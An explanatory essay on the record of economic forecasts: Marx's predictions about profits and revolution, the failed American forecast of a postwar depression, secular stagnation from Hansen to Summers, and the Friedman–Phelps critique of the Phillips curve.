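An economy that produces only corn shows why. Suppose a farm needs 20 sacks of seed and ten workers to grow 100 sacks, and pays each worker 6 sacks. Its costs are 80 sacks and its profit is 20, a rate of 25%. A new method grows the same 100 sacks with 50 sacks of seed and four workers. At the same wage, costs fall to 74 sacks and profit rises to 26, a rate of 35%. Seed per worker rises more than sixfold, as Marx would have expected, but the rate of profit rises too. It falls below 25% only if workers get a large raise.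 At 8 sacks each, costs are 82 sacks and the rate is 22%. Okishio proved the result for an economy with many industries, where a new technique in one changes the prices that all the others pay.

Under his assumptions, new techniques can lower the rate of profit only if real wages rise. That makes it very hard to maintain both that workers will get absolutely poorer and that innovation will drive profits down. Marx could not easily have resolved this conflict by giving up his forecast about wages, because he wrote that nothing was "more absurd" than to explain falling profits by rising wages, though he allowed for exceptions.

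Marxist economists have two main replies. The first is that real wages do not stay constant for decades, so Okishio's theorem may have little bearing on actual history. The second comes from Freeman, who claims to have refuted the theorem and objects that Okishio solved for all prices at once instead of following them through time. A firm that bought its machines before they became cheaper has to earn a return on what it paid, so its rate of profit may fall even though a firm buying the same machines today would do well. This reply relies on a different definition of the rate of profit, and economists still disagree about which definition is right for Marx's law.

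### What happened to profits

Britain's early industrialization fits Okishio better than Marx. Between 1800 and 1830 employers introduced many new techniques and real wages did not grow. Allen finds that the rate of profit rose from near 10% in the late eighteenth century to 15% early in the nineteenth and more than 20% by mid-century, then stayed about level until the First World War. He calculates profits by subtracting wages and rents from national income, so any errors in those figures carry over into his estimates. However, the surviving accounts of cotton and wool firms show similar rates.

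In his chapters on the rate of profit, Marx assumed that it was falling and criticized earlier economists for failing to explain why. If Allen is right, the rate in Britain had roughly doubled by the time Marx wrote them.

For more recent decades, Basu and colleagues used national accounts from the Extended Penn World Table, a database of output, capital and labour's share in 170 countries. They divided the world's total profits by its total capital. This is equivalent to averaging the countries' profit rates and weighting each by its share of the world's capital, whereas some earlier studies had weighted by national income, which gives the wrong total. They then split the rate of profit into two parts:

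profit / capital = (profit / output) × (output / capital)

| Average change per year | 1960–1980 | 1981–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of profit | −0.70% | −0.09% |
| Profit share of output | +0.20% | +0.32% |
| Output per unit of capital | −0.90% | −0.41% |

These are percentage changes in the rate, not percentage points. The trend for 1960–1980 amounts to a fall of about 13%, for example from a profit rate of 15% to 13%, and the trend since 1981 to a fall of about 3% over almost four decades. For much of the period the estimate covers far fewer than 170 countries, because the authors had exchange rates for only 25 countries in the 1960s. In the 25 countries with complete data, nearly all of them rich, the declines were steeper, at 1.24% and 0.32% a year.

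*Marx's law of profitability*, a sympathetic account by the Marxist economist Roberts, describes a similar result by Tomas Rotta and Rishabh Kumar for 43 countries between 2000 and 2014. They found that capital grew faster than surplus value, both measured per unit of wages, and that the world rate of profit fell from 13.7% just before the 2008 financial crisis to 12.7% in 2014. The rate would probably fall between the top of a boom and a weak recovery whether or not Marx was right.

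Basu and colleagues consider their finding exactly in line with Marx, and it does have the form his theory predicts. Profits fell relative to capital because capital grew faster than output. Workers' pay cannot have been the cause, since the profit share rose.

But standard growth theory also predicts a falling return on capital, because a country with little capital gets a lot of extra output from its first machines and less from later ones. Western Europe and Japan were rebuilding after the war in the 1950s and 1960s, so output per unit of capital would probably have fallen there even if Marx's theory of value were false. Productivity growth also slowed sharply in rich countries after 1973. That would reduce the return on capital too, but Marx had insisted that the rate of profit falls because labour becomes more productive. To confirm his mechanism, researchers would have to separate it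 from these other causes, for example by showing that profits fell most where machines replaced workers fastest. The decline since 1960 is consistent with his theory but is only weak evidence for it.

### The revolution and where it came

Marx and Engels explained in detail why they expected workers to revolt. Factories would bring them together in large numbers, machines would make their jobs and wages more alike, and small shopkeepers and craftsmen would go bankrupt and join them. Each economic crisis would be worse than the one before. Workers would form unions and then a party. By hiring them, the capitalists would have produced their own "grave-diggers". Marx and Engels called the fall of the capitalists and the victory of the workers "equally inevitable".

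The *Manifesto* contains one forecast that is close to having a date. It predicted that Germany was about to have a middle-class revolution against its kings, and that this would be "the prelude to an immediately following proletarian revolution." Within weeks of publication, revolutions broke out in Germany and much of Europe. Royal armies had defeated them by the end of 1849, and no workers' revolution followed. Engels admitted in 1895 that he and Marx had been wrong about how ready Europe was for one.

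Marx's general theory suggested that revolution would come in the most industrialized countries, above all Britain. British workers formed unions, most working men got the vote between 1867 and 1918, and in 1945 voters elected a Labour government that nationalized the coal mines and railways by Act of Parliament. Schwartz argues that rising prosperity in the 1860s and 1870s ended the chances of socialism in Britain. Marx had partly foreseen a peaceful route, saying in an 1872 speech in Amsterdam that workers in Britain and America might reach their goal without violence.

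Germany came closest to the forecast. Its officially Marxist Social Democrats won about a third of the vote in 1912 and became the largest party in parliament. In November 1918, after Germany had lost the war, sailors and workers brought down the emperor. But the party's leaders wanted a parliamentary republic, and two months later they sent troops against the communists trying to go further.

The revolutions that lasted took place in Russia in 1917 and China in 1949. About four in five Russians were peasants, and the Chinese Communists used a peasant army to win a civil war after years of Japanese occupation. In 1882 Marx and Engels allowed that Russia might move directly from village landholding to communism, but only if its revolution set off workers' revolutions in the West. In 1917 Lenin was also counting on revolutions in the West to follow Russia's. Czechoslovakia, which was industrial,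 comes closest to an exception, but the Communists took power there in 1948 with Soviet backing.

Marx and Engels wrongly assumed that industrial growth would make workers poorer, more alike and therefore more revolutionary. Workers' wages rose instead, and once they could vote they had a less dangerous way to get what they wanted. The *Manifesto* calls the modern state a committee for managing the affairs of the capitalist class, which implies that workers can expect little from it. Yet it also mentions that English workers had just won a law limiting factory hours to ten a day. Marx and Engels thought the real benefit of such victories was that they united workers, and did not expect a long series of them to make revolution unattractive.

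### Bernstein's revision

Some Marxists noticed the problem early. Eduard Bernstein, a German Social Democrat and friend of Engels, argued in a series of articles from 1896 and a book in 1899 that the theory no longer fitted the facts. The number of property owners was growing, small farms and businesses were surviving, and workers were gaining from unions and elections. He concluded that the party should openly work for reforms instead of waiting for capitalism to collapse.

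Bernstein's party condemned these views at its congresses, although in practice it mostly did what he recommended. He had also suggested that credit and cartels were making severe general crises less likely. Rosa Luxemburg, the revolutionary who led the opposition to him, answered that capitalism had only postponed its crises. Her forecast was better, since the worst depression in the history of capitalism began in 1929. Bernstein was right about wages and small businesses, which he could check in the tax and census records.

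### Popper's charge and the Marxist reply

Karl Popper, who had briefly been a communist as a teenager in Vienna, accepted that Marx's theory began as science because it made predictions that could turn out to be false. He thought some did, and that Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the events to make them agree. This saved the theory but meant that no evidence could count against it. Lakatos later made much the same criticism, and Schwartz repeats it.

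In 1916, Lenin explained the lack of revolution in the West by arguing that profits from colonies allowed capitalists to buy off the better-paid workers at home. This is better than a mere excuse because it can be tested separately from Marx's theory, but the evidence fits it poorly. Real wages also rose quickly in Sweden, which had almost no colonies, and Swedish workers also chose reform over revolution.

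Vidal offers a different defense, that Marx never made the forecast. He argues that "inevitable" was a rhetorical flourish in a pamphlet meant to recruit workers, and that recruiting would be unnecessary if revolution were bound to happen. The idea of the working class as grave-digger takes up about six pages of the *Manifesto* and three of the more than 2,000 in *Capital*. Elsewhere Marx wrote about what kept workers from uniting, such as the hostility between English and Irish workers in England. Vidal also reads him as expecting living standards to rise. On this reading, Marx identified tendencies towards conflict, but politics determined whether they led to revolution.

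The defense is strongest for profits, where Marx used the word "tendency" and listed the opposing forces. It is weaker for revolution, because Marx and Engels attached no condition to the sentence about inevitable victory, and millions of their followers took it literally. In its 1891 program, the German party declared that economic development was destroying small businesses with the necessity of a law of nature. If Vidal is right about what Marx meant, the absence of a revolution in Britain does not refute the theory, but a revolution there would not have counted in its favor either.

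### Large firms and recurring crises

Marx was right about several things that were not obvious in 1848. Most firms were small then, and he expected competition to concentrate production in giant ones. Vidal notes that by the late 1920s Ford employed 100,000 people at one complex near Detroit, and that Walmart now employs more than a million. Marx also expected most people to end up working for wages. According to figures Vidal takes from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, capitalists with at least ten employees make up no more than about 2% of the labour force in six rich countries. But the middle class did not disappear. Managers and highly trained professionals are a quarter to a third of the labour force, and many own shares.

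A simple rule would have predicted crises nearly as well as Marx did. Financial panics had hit Britain in 1825, 1837 and 1847, so anyone could have predicted another within about ten years, and it came in 1857. But Marx deserves more credit than the rule, because he argued that crises came from the way capitalism works when Ricardo and many other leading economists denied that an economy could produce too much of everything at once. His claim that crises would keep getting worse has a mixed record. Schwartz reports that British slumps did not become more severe in the second half of the nineteenth century. The depression of the 1930s was worse than any of those slumps, but the recession after 2008, though severe, was much milder than the 1930s depression.

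## The depression economists expected after 1945

Unemployment in the United States stayed high from 1930 until the country began to arm for the Second World War. By the first half of 1945 the government was buying almost half of everything the country produced, 12 million people were in the armed forces, and fewer than a million were looking for work. Many economists expected the depression to come back once the war orders stopped.

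In 1943 Paul Samuelson, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, warned that if the war ended within six months and the government then rushed to send soldiers home, drop price controls and cut its deficit, the result would be "the greatest period of unemployment and industrial dislocation" that any economy had ever faced. Cafe Hayek's *Post-war “austerity”* (2012), a blog post by an opponent of Keynesian economics, quotes the whole passage. The war went on for about two more years, so the forecast can't strictly be tested, although in 1945 and 1946 the government did most of the other things he described. Samuelson also thought that postponed purchases could keep demand strong for 18 to 24 months, according to *Expectations of a Post-WWII Depression* (Thies, 2021).

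### How Hagen reached eight million unemployed

The forecasters used a simplified version of the theory John Maynard Keynes published in 1936. In that theory, total spending determines how much firms produce and how many people they employ, and households spend a fairly stable share of any extra income. When the government cancels an order for tanks, the tank workers buy less, so shopkeepers and tailors earn less and cut their own spending. Output therefore falls by more than the original cut, and economists call the ratio of the total fall to the original cut the multiplier.

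Everett Hagen, an economist in the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, prepared the best-known forecast just after Japan surrendered in August 1945. Hagen and Kirkpatrick (1947) set out his equations in *Forecasting Gross National Product and Employment during the Transition Period*. All amounts are in billions of dollars a year at early 1945 prices. Gross national product (GNP) is the value of everything the country produces.

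Hagen first estimated disposable income, which is what households have left after tax. For the first half of 1946 he got

disposable income = 45.2 + 0.468 × GNP

Figures for 1929–40 showed that households spent about 63 cents of each extra dollar of disposable income on services and on nondurable goods such as food and clothing. Combining the two relationships gave

spending on nondurables and services = 36.9 + 0.294 × GNP

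Hagen treated all other spending as "autonomous", meaning that he estimated it separately instead of deriving it from GNP. For the first quarter of 1946 his list was:

| Type of spending | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Government | 49.0 |
| Private investment, including net exports | 13.3 |
| Cars and other durable consumer goods | 10.5 |
| Rent | 6.0 |
| Nondurables and services | 36.9 + 0.294 × GNP |
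| Adjustment for shortages and postponed purchases | −1.5 |
| Total | 114.2 + 0.294 × GNP |

Total spending has to equal GNP, so GNP = 114.2 / (1 − 0.294) = 161.8. The multiplier is 1 / (1 − 0.294), or about 1.42, so each billion dollars cut from government spending lowers GNP by $1.42 billion.

Hagen then divided output by an estimate of output per worker and got 46.5 million civilian jobs. He expected a labor force of 62.8 million, of whom 8.2 million would still be in uniform, which left 8.1 million unemployed. He published a more favorable and a less favorable projection, but both gave 8.1 million unemployed for that quarter.

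### What happened

Sapir (1949) compared the forecast with the outcome in *Review of Economic Forecasts for the Transition Period*. He had helped make a similar forecast at the federal Budget Bureau.

| First quarter of 1946 | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| GNP ($ billion) | 161.8 | 183.7 |
| Government spending | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Private investment | 13.3 | 23.1 |
| Consumer spending | 99.5 | 121.0 |
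| Labour force (millions) | 62.8 | 59.2 |
| Civilian employment | 46.5 | 51.3 |
| Armed forces | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Unemployed | 8.1 | 2.7 |

Sapir thought the size of these errors mattered less than their direction. He and his colleagues had predicted that demand would be too low and prices would tend to fall, but demand was too high and prices rose. An error of 10 or 15% in the other direction would have done far less harm, he wrote, because the economists would at least have been worrying about the right problem.

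Unemployment was 0.8 million in the first half of 1945, so a forecast of no change would have been closer to the actual 2.7 million than Hagen's forecast of 8.1 million. His output forecast was more accurate than a forecast of no change. At early 1945 prices, GNP fell from about $206 billion to $175 billion, and Hagen had predicted $162 billion. The US Commerce Department now estimates that production fell by 12% between 1945 and 1947, although economists disagree about how to compare output before and after price controls ended. Hagen was right that ending the war would cause a large drop in output, but wrong to expect mass unemployment to follow.

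### Why the forecast failed

Hagen underestimated how much households would spend on nondurable goods. In the year to June 1946 they spent $71 billion on them, against his forecast of $59 billion. He had already allowed for the rush to buy cars and refrigerators with wartime savings, which people often use to explain the boom. He assumed that households would buy every durable good the factories could make, and forecast that they would spend $10.1 billion on durables. They spent $10.3 billion.

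During the war, families who could not buy a car mostly saved the money, and Hagen expected them to keep doing so while cars remained scarce after the war. Instead, they bought clothes, jewelry and restaurant meals. Households had saved 28% of their disposable income in 1944. Hagen's figures implied that they would save about 18% in early 1946, but they saved 12%, which was normal for peacetime.

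Wartime savings may have encouraged households to save less of what they earned, but the evidence is indirect. In a government survey of about 3,000 households in early 1946, most did not plan to draw on their savings for cars or appliances and preferred to pay out of income. Sapir suspected that having money in the bank made people comfortable saving less, but the survey did not ask about that.

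Private investment was $10 billion higher than forecast. Hagen had assumed that shortages of labour and materials would hold it down, but factories switched to civilian production faster than he expected, builders found more lumber and bricks, and foreign customers bought more. Businesses also became more willing to invest as their orders grew.

The labour force was 3.6 million smaller than forecast. Hagen admitted that he had overlooked how many veterans would rest before looking for work, and war workers also left work for good faster than he expected. Unemployment was therefore low partly because people who were not looking for work did not count as unemployed. The economist Rufus Tucker argued that his own forecast of 4.15 million unemployed was nearly right if one counted veterans who were in school or drawing a special allowance, which lasted up to 52 weeks. But the smaller labour force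 does not explain the whole error. Employers also provided 4.8 million more civilian jobs than Hagen expected, which more than offset the three million additional people the armed forces released.

Tax policy and payments to veterans helped sustain employment and household income. Until the end of 1945, companies in the highest bracket of the excess profits tax could deduct wages from their taxable profits, so keeping a worker cost them only 14.5% of the wage. Many kept their staff while they refitted their factories. Congress also cut taxes more, and paid veterans more, than the forecasters had assumed. Using actual GNP, Hagen's equation predicts household income of $131 billion after tax, but households received $138 billion.

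Finally, the forecasters assumed that the government would keep its price controls, but it began to relax them within months. Wholesale prices rose 7% between the end of the war and June 1946. Consumer prices rose about 18% during 1946, mostly after Congress let the controls lapse that summer. People and firms that expected higher prices had a reason to buy early.

### Did the model fail or only its inputs?

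Hagen wrote that the method did not cause the errors. He had stated his assumptions about taxes and price controls, and he could hardly have known what Congress would do. The total gap between expected and actual autonomous spending was also small, at $2.7 billion, because investment rose by about as much as government spending fell short.

Sapir's figures allow a direct test of Hagen's defense. Given households' actual disposable income, the forecasting method yields consumer spending of $110.8 billion, but the actual figure was $121 billion. So nearly half of the $21.5 billion error in consumer spending remains even when the income is right, and that part came from the model's account of how people behave.

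Klein (1946), in *A Post-Mortem on Transition Predictions of National Product*, blamed the same part of the model. Lawrence Klein, a young Keynesian who later won a Nobel prize for building economic models, argued that families first decide how much to spend in total and then divide it among goods. If there are no cars to buy, they spend the money on something else. Sapir tried an equation of this kind, fitted to data from before the war, in which households spend about 81 cents of each extra dollar of disposable income on goods and services of every kind. With Hagen's own figures for government spending, investment and taxes, it gives

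GNP = 49.0 + 13.3 + 43.8 + 0.377 × GNP = 170

That would have removed more than a third of the error. Also using the actual figures for government spending, investment and disposable income raises the estimate to about $180 billion, which is 2% too low.

The forecast of depression depended on an assumption added to Keynes's general theory, that people who could not buy durable goods would save the money. With a different assumption, the theory could have produced a forecast of boom. Klein made such a forecast in the summer of 1945, with low unemployment and rising prices, but according to Sapir he kept it "under lock and key". The failed forecast of depression therefore counts less against the theory, but the theory gave policymakers little guidance until somebody had settled whether people would save or spend that money. Klein's equation would have overestimated consumer spending by about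 a fifth in 1944, when rationing held purchases down, and by the end of 1946 its estimate was $5 billion too low.

Cochrane (2012), in *Negative stimulus 1946*, offers a more hostile diagnosis. He thinks Klein came close to the right answer but missed that households do not base their spending on this year's income at all. In the 1950s Milton Friedman argued that people spend according to the income they expect over many years, so a temporary loss of pay need not make them cut back much. The idea has proved useful, but it does not explain much of what happened in 1946, because disposable income hardly fell and people instead changed how much of it they saved.

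### The forecasters who expected a boom

Wladimir Woytinsky, an economist who worked on social security, predicted in 1945 that about 2.3 million people would be unemployed in August 1946. The actual figure was 2.1 million. He also correctly expected unemployment to peak in March 1946. He had studied what happened after earlier wars, especially the First World War, and estimated how quickly veterans and munitions workers would find jobs. He wrote that people in wartime save "mainly for a bright day" rather than for a rainy day, as they do in peacetime.

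In *Comments on "Forecasting Gross National Product and Employment during the Transition Period"* (Woytinsky, Nienstaedt and colleagues, 1947), Woytinsky criticized Hagen for calculating unemployment as the small difference between two large numbers. An error of 3% in the labour force alone would come to about two million people. Adding likely errors in output, hours and productivity, he put the possible error in unemployment at eight million, as large as the forecast itself.

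In *What Was Wrong in Forecasts of Postwar Depression?*, Woytinsky (1947) counted about thirty forecasts. Roughly half predicted depression, and nearly all of those came from Keynesians, while most forecasts by other economists were correct. He concluded that the Keynesians had first feared a depression and then found equations that predicted one.

His count is useful because it includes failures and successes from the same period, but he sorted the forecasts himself, after his own had turned out well. His record was also less consistent than it looks. He expected GNP in 1946 to be slightly lower than Hagen did, and he got unemployment right partly by assuming that output per worker would fall much further than it did. The Econometric Institute, a private forecasting firm, also expected full employment. It predicted about 2.3 million unemployed for May 1946, which was the actual figure.

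Businesses were more optimistic than the Washington economists, though not consistently. Before the war in Europe ended, manufacturers told the Commerce Department that they planned to spend two and a half times as much on plant and equipment as they had in an average year from 1929 to 1940. Yet the sales they expected implied a GNP of only $150 billion, lower than Hagen's forecast. Share prices rose strongly from the end of the war until February 1946.

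In polls at the end of 1943, 74% of Americans told Gallup and 66% told Roper that they planned at least one major purchase after the war. But Thies finds that by 1947 the public, business and economists all expected a recession. An economist at Standard & Poor's said the spring of 1947 might be remembered as the start of "the most widely-advertised recession on record". No recession came that year, though a mild one began in late 1948.

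### Hansen's secular stagnation

Many of the economists who predicted a postwar depression already believed that the private economy had become too weak to employ everyone. Alvin Hansen of Harvard had argued this in his December 1938 presidential address to the American Economic Association, published as *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth* (1939). The economy had slumped again in 1937, long before recovering from the last slump. Hansen described "sick recoveries which die in their infancy" and called the condition secular (long-term) stagnation.

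Hansen argued that when people save part of their income, somebody has to borrow and spend that money, or firms cannot sell everything they produce at full employment. In the nineteenth century, Americans had invested in houses for a fast-growing population, railways and farms for new territory, and factories for new industries. Hansen thought all three kinds of investment were declining because population growth had slowed sharply, the frontier had closed, and recent inventions required less capital than railways or cars had. Unless the government made up the difference, he expected output to settle at a level too low to employ everyone.

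The forecast of slow population growth failed first. The US population grew by 0.7% a year in the 1930s and by 1.6% a year from 1946 to 1970 (Eslake 2014, *Secular Stagnation*). The baby boom filled new suburbs, and within a generation Ehrlich and others were warning of overpopulation. Investment also stayed high, and unemployment averaged less than 5% in the 1950s and 1960s.

The population grew rapidly after the war, so the postwar boom does not show what would have happened if population growth had stayed slow. Hansen's theory even predicts strong investment after rapid population growth. But he had also said that important new inventions were lacking, and the following decades brought jet travel, television and computers. Governments also spent far more than before the war, partly on defense, so his supporters could argue that public spending had prevented the stagnation. Backhouse (2015)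 describes this argument as a defense of the thesis after postwar growth had made it hard to maintain. It is a reasonable reading of a conditional forecast, but Hansen had given no date and had not said how much public spending would be enough, so it is hard to say what would have proved him wrong.

Economists gradually stopped discussing secular stagnation. Backhouse and Boianovsky find in *Secular stagnation* that academic journals used the term increasingly often until 1950 and less often afterwards. In VoxEU's *Secular stagnation*, they add that later theories, which assumed rational people trading in competitive markets, left little room for a permanent shortage of demand.

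### The revival after 2013

On 8 November 2013 Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, revived the phrase "secular stagnation" in a talk at the International Monetary Fund. Five years after the financial crisis, interest rates were near zero and the recovery was still slow. Conversable Economist's *Secular Stagnation Back to Alvin Hansen* (2013) describes the many responses to the talk over the following month.

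Summers used the concept of a natural rate of interest, the inflation-adjusted interest rate at which the economy has full employment and stable prices. Suppose people want to save so much, and firms to invest so little, that this rate is −3%. If inflation is 1%, the central bank would have to set its interest rate at −2%. The bank cannot set its rate far below zero, because people would withdraw their money and hold cash. Borrowing therefore stays too expensive and demand too low. Like Hansen, Summers blamed slower population growth. He also blamed rising inequality and cheaper capital goods.

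The following years partly supported Summers. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, kept its interest rate near zero until the end of 2015 and never raised it above 2.5% before the pandemic. Inflation stayed around or below the Fed's 2% target even when unemployment fell to 3.5% in 2019, although the Phillips curve, the supposed trade-off between inflation and unemployment, suggested that prices should rise faster. But with unemployment that low, the economy did not have Hansen's "immovable core" of joblessness. Summers's supporters replied that reaching 3.5% had required very low interest rates and large government deficits.

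After the pandemic the problem changed from too little demand to too much. US inflation passed 9% in June 2022, and the Federal Reserve raised its rate above 5% the next year without causing a recession. Summers had warned in early 2021 that the government's stimulus was large enough to cause inflation. In 2023 he said he did not expect secular stagnation to return. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, disagreed, arguing that the forces that had pushed interest rates down for decades were still present.

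By the end of 2025 the Federal Reserve had cut its rate to between 3.5 and 3.75%. Its officials' median estimate of where the rate would settle in the long run was 3%, compared with 2.5% in 2019 and more than 4% in 2012. With inflation at 2%, the 3% estimate implies a natural rate of about 1%, which is low by historical standards but not negative. Economists still disagree about whether the low rates before the pandemic or the higher ones since are the exception. The US government also ran a deficit of about 6% of national income in 2025, when unemployment was low. Hansen and Summers had both recommended public borrowing to remedy weak private demand, so higher interest rates alongside such a deficit do not show whether private demand would be strong enough without it.

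## Friedman, Phelps and the breakdown of the Phillips curve

After 1945 governments had more trouble with rising prices than with the depression many economists had feared. Economists began to ask how much inflation a country had to accept to keep people in work. In 1958 A. W. Phillips of the London School of Economics plotted almost a century of British wage growth against unemployment. Wages had risen quickly when unemployment was low, and slowly or not at all when it was high. Economists soon drew the same graph with price inflation in place of wage growth, and called both versions the Phillips curve.

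Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a Phillips curve for the United States in 1960. They guessed that stable prices would go with about 5.5% unemployment, and that reducing unemployment to 3% would mean about 4.5% inflation a year. They called the curve a "menu", but warned that it covered only the next few years. They thought a long spell of high unemployment might lead people to expect lower inflation, which would shift the curve down, or might leave more workers stuck without jobs, which would shift it up. They also suspected that rising prices make people expect further rises, but left open whether inflation would then keep accelerating.

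### Why the curve should shift

Phelps (1967) and Friedman (1968) argued that the Phillips curve would break down if policymakers tried to exploit it. Phelps made the case in *Phillips Curves, Expectations of Inflation and Optimal Unemployment over Time*, and Friedman in *The Role of Monetary Policy*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association. Suppose prices have been stable and the central bank tries to lower unemployment by creating money faster. People spend more, and firms raise prices sooner than wages. Labour is now cheaper relative to what firms sell, so they hire more. Workers take the jobs because they still judge wages by the old prices. Once they notice that prices have risen, they ask for higher pay, firms stop hiring, and unemployment goes back up. Only another unexpected rise in prices would bring it down again.

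Friedman used the term "natural rate" for the level to which unemployment returns. He thought that minimum wages and strong unions raised it and better information about vacancies lowered it, but that creating money had no lasting effect on it.

If *u* is unemployment, *u*\* is the natural rate and *a* is a positive number, the argument comes down to

inflation = expected inflation − *a*(*u* − *u*\*)

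When people expect stable prices, this is an ordinary Phillips curve. When they expect 4% inflation, they add 4% to the wages and prices they would otherwise have set, and the curve moves up by four points. If inflation turns out to be exactly what people expected, the last term must be zero, so *u* equals *u*\*. No steady rate of inflation, however high, can therefore keep unemployment below the natural rate.

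If *a* = 0.5 and people expect inflation to be whatever it was last year, a government that holds unemployment two points below *u*\* keeps inflation one point higher than people expect. If prices are stable at the start, inflation is 1% in the first year, 2% in the second and 10% in the tenth. If unemployment then returns to *u*\*, inflation stops rising but stays at 10%. To get back to stable prices, the government would have to keep unemployment two points above *u*\* for ten years, or four points above it for five.

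### What the two economists forecast

Friedman and Phelps both forecast that if policymakers kept unemployment below the natural rate, inflation would keep accelerating. Friedman added that keeping unemployment above that rate would produce accelerating deflation. Neither gave a date or said how high inflation would go.

Friedman used a target of 3% unemployment as a made-up example and did not accuse the Federal Reserve of pursuing it. He also said that nobody could estimate the natural rate accurately. His only figures about unemployment were guesses that the first effects of unexpected inflation would last two to five years before beginning to reverse, and that full adjustment would take a couple of decades. He came closest to an unconditional forecast when he remarked that the money supply could not keep growing so fast for long "without appreciable inflation."

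Phelps thought that holding unemployment below *u*\* forever would end in hyperinflation, but he did not expect governments to go that far. He thought they would more likely let both unemployment and inflation rise gradually until unemployment was back at *u*\* and inflation was much higher than they had expected, which fairly describes the following decade.

### Inflation and unemployment in the 1960s and 1970s

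In 1961 US unemployment was 6.7% and inflation was about 1%. The figures from 1965 onward come from *Recovering Keynesian Phillips Curve Theory* (Palley, 2018), a critique of Friedman. Its inflation figures cover the prices of everything the country produced.

| Year | Inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| 1967 | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| 1969 | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| 1971 | 5.2% | 5.9% |
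| 1973 | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| 1974 | 10.1% | 5.6% |
| 1975 | 9.1% | 8.5% |

Until 1969 the United States moved along a Phillips curve, with unemployment falling as inflation rose. Then the relationship broke down. In 1971 unemployment was just under 6%, a rate at which Samuelson and Solow's curve implied roughly stable prices, but inflation was above 5%. In 1979 unemployment was again just under 6%, and consumer prices rose by 11%.

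Palley thinks Friedman was lucky. Oil producers raised their prices sharply at the end of 1973, which increased both inflation and unemployment, and Friedman's theory did not account for such an event. This is a good reason not to count the double-digit inflation of 1974 as a success for the theory. But the oil price rise cannot explain why unemployment had already risen by more than two points between 1969 and 1971 without bringing inflation down. Palley replies that Keynesians could also explain those years by assuming that people adjust their expectations gradually. This hardly differs from Friedman and Phelps's explanation, which makes the same assumption.

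### The weight on expected inflation

The forecast of endless acceleration holds only if each point of expected inflation adds a full point to actual inflation. If the weight on expected inflation is less than one, a permanent trade-off between inflation and unemployment remains. With a weight of 0.34, the policy in the worked example would raise inflation to about 1.5%, where it would stay.

Economists immediately began estimating the weight on past inflation. Hall and Sargent (2017), in *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address*, recount that Solow, James Tobin and Robert Gordon all found it to be less than one and concluded that Friedman was only partly right. The estimates then rose. In *Should We Reject the Natural Rate Hypothesis?*, a review of fifty years of evidence, Blanchard (2018) notes that George Perry's estimate was 0.34 in 1970 and 1.0 in 1978.

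Thomas Sargent and Robert Lucas had argued in the early 1970s that the first tests were misleading because they assumed that people expect recent inflation to continue in full, although in the past it had usually died down. Suppose inflation tends to halve from one year to the next. After a year of 4% inflation, sensible workers expect 2% and ask for an extra 2% in wages, as Friedman's theory requires. An economist who assumes that they expect 4% will estimate a weight of 0.5 on expected inflation, because wages rise by only half that 4%. In the 1970s inflation stopped dying down, so the same method would have given a weight close to one.

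This argument also made the theory harder to refute, because a low weight on past inflation was no longer evidence against it unless somebody measured expectations separately. In 1973 Lucas used a test that did not depend on the weight, comparing countries and finding that those with high inflation did not have lower unemployment.

In 1976 Lucas generalized the point into the Lucas critique. Statistical relationships in past data depend partly on what people expected the government to do, so they may break down when the government changes its policy. Sargent illustrated this with American football. A team has four attempts to advance ten yards, and it often kicks the ball away on the fourth. If the league allowed only three attempts, teams would start kicking on the third, but a forecaster who relied on old games would predict almost no kicks on that attempt. Forecasters can use the critique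 to judge when to distrust an extrapolation, but not to estimate how much behavior will change.

### Whether the address was a prophecy

Many economists describe the address as a famous prediction that came true. Cochrane (2018), in *Friedman 1968 at 50*, gives the usual account, in which inflation rose until 1970 and then coincided with high unemployment, as Friedman had predicted. Mankiw and Reis (2017), in *Friedman's Presidential Address in the Evolution of Macroeconomic Thought*, call it a turning point. They acknowledge that Samuelson and Solow had mentioned expectations, but regard this as a caveat most readers overlooked.

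Forder (2018) disagrees in *What was the message of Friedman's Presidential Address*. He finds that economists had known the argument about expectations for years, and that Friedman had stated it in 1958, when he wrote that a policy of steadily rising prices would end in runaway inflation. The address was mainly a case for making the money supply grow at a fixed rate. In a draft from July 1967, Friedman used an unemployment target of 4%, the government's actual goal, but he later changed it to 3%, which made the example more clearly hypothetical. According to Forder, Friedman did not present the address as a forecast until 1975, after the inflation had happened.

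Edward Nelson, an economist at the Federal Reserve, agrees that Friedman had made the argument before. But according to Conversable Economist's summary of his paper, he argues that Samuelson and Solow did believe in a permanent trade-off. Forder (2010), in *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, rejects that reading.

Forder is right that the address did not predict the 1970s, because Friedman never said the United States would meet his condition. Forder's claim that the idea was familiar is less convincing. Samuelson and Solow had declined to say whether inflation would keep accelerating, and after the address Solow and Tobin published estimates suggesting it would not. Economists may have agreed that expectations mattered, but they disagreed about whether expectations mattered enough to remove the trade-off. Friedman and Phelps turned out to be closer to the truth on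 that question.

### The missing deflation after 2008

The recession of the early 1980s fitted the theory well. Krugman (2018) points out in *The death of acceleration* that unemployment rose above 10% and then came back down, while inflation fell by about five percentage points and stayed lower. After the financial crisis of 2008, unemployment again reached 10%, but inflation ended up about where it had started.

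Blanchard's figures show that the simple version of the theory predicted far too large a fall in inflation after 2008. He adds up the amounts by which unemployment exceeded 5% in each year after 2008 and gets about 20 percentage points. With *a* = 0.5 and expectations equal to last year's inflation, inflation should have fallen by ten points, from about 2% to −8%. Even with *a* = 0.2, it should have fallen to −2%.

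Blanchard finds that the Phillips curve has flattened since the mid-1990s, meaning that *a* is smaller, for reasons he calls largely mysterious. He also finds the weight on past inflation had fallen back to about zero by the 2010s. People seem to have expected about 2% inflation whatever had happened the year before. They may have trusted the central bank to keep to its target, or inflation may have been so low that they stopped paying attention to it.

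The difference matters for policy. If people trust the central bank, it will lose that trust when it pushes unemployment below the natural rate, and inflation will accelerate as Friedman said. If they are merely not paying attention, the bank might be able to keep unemployment below that rate for a long time, as long as inflation stays low enough to ignore. Blanchard's survey evidence suggests some trust and some inattention. Professional forecasters followed underlying inflation closely, while consumers reacted only to conspicuous changes such as the price of petrol.

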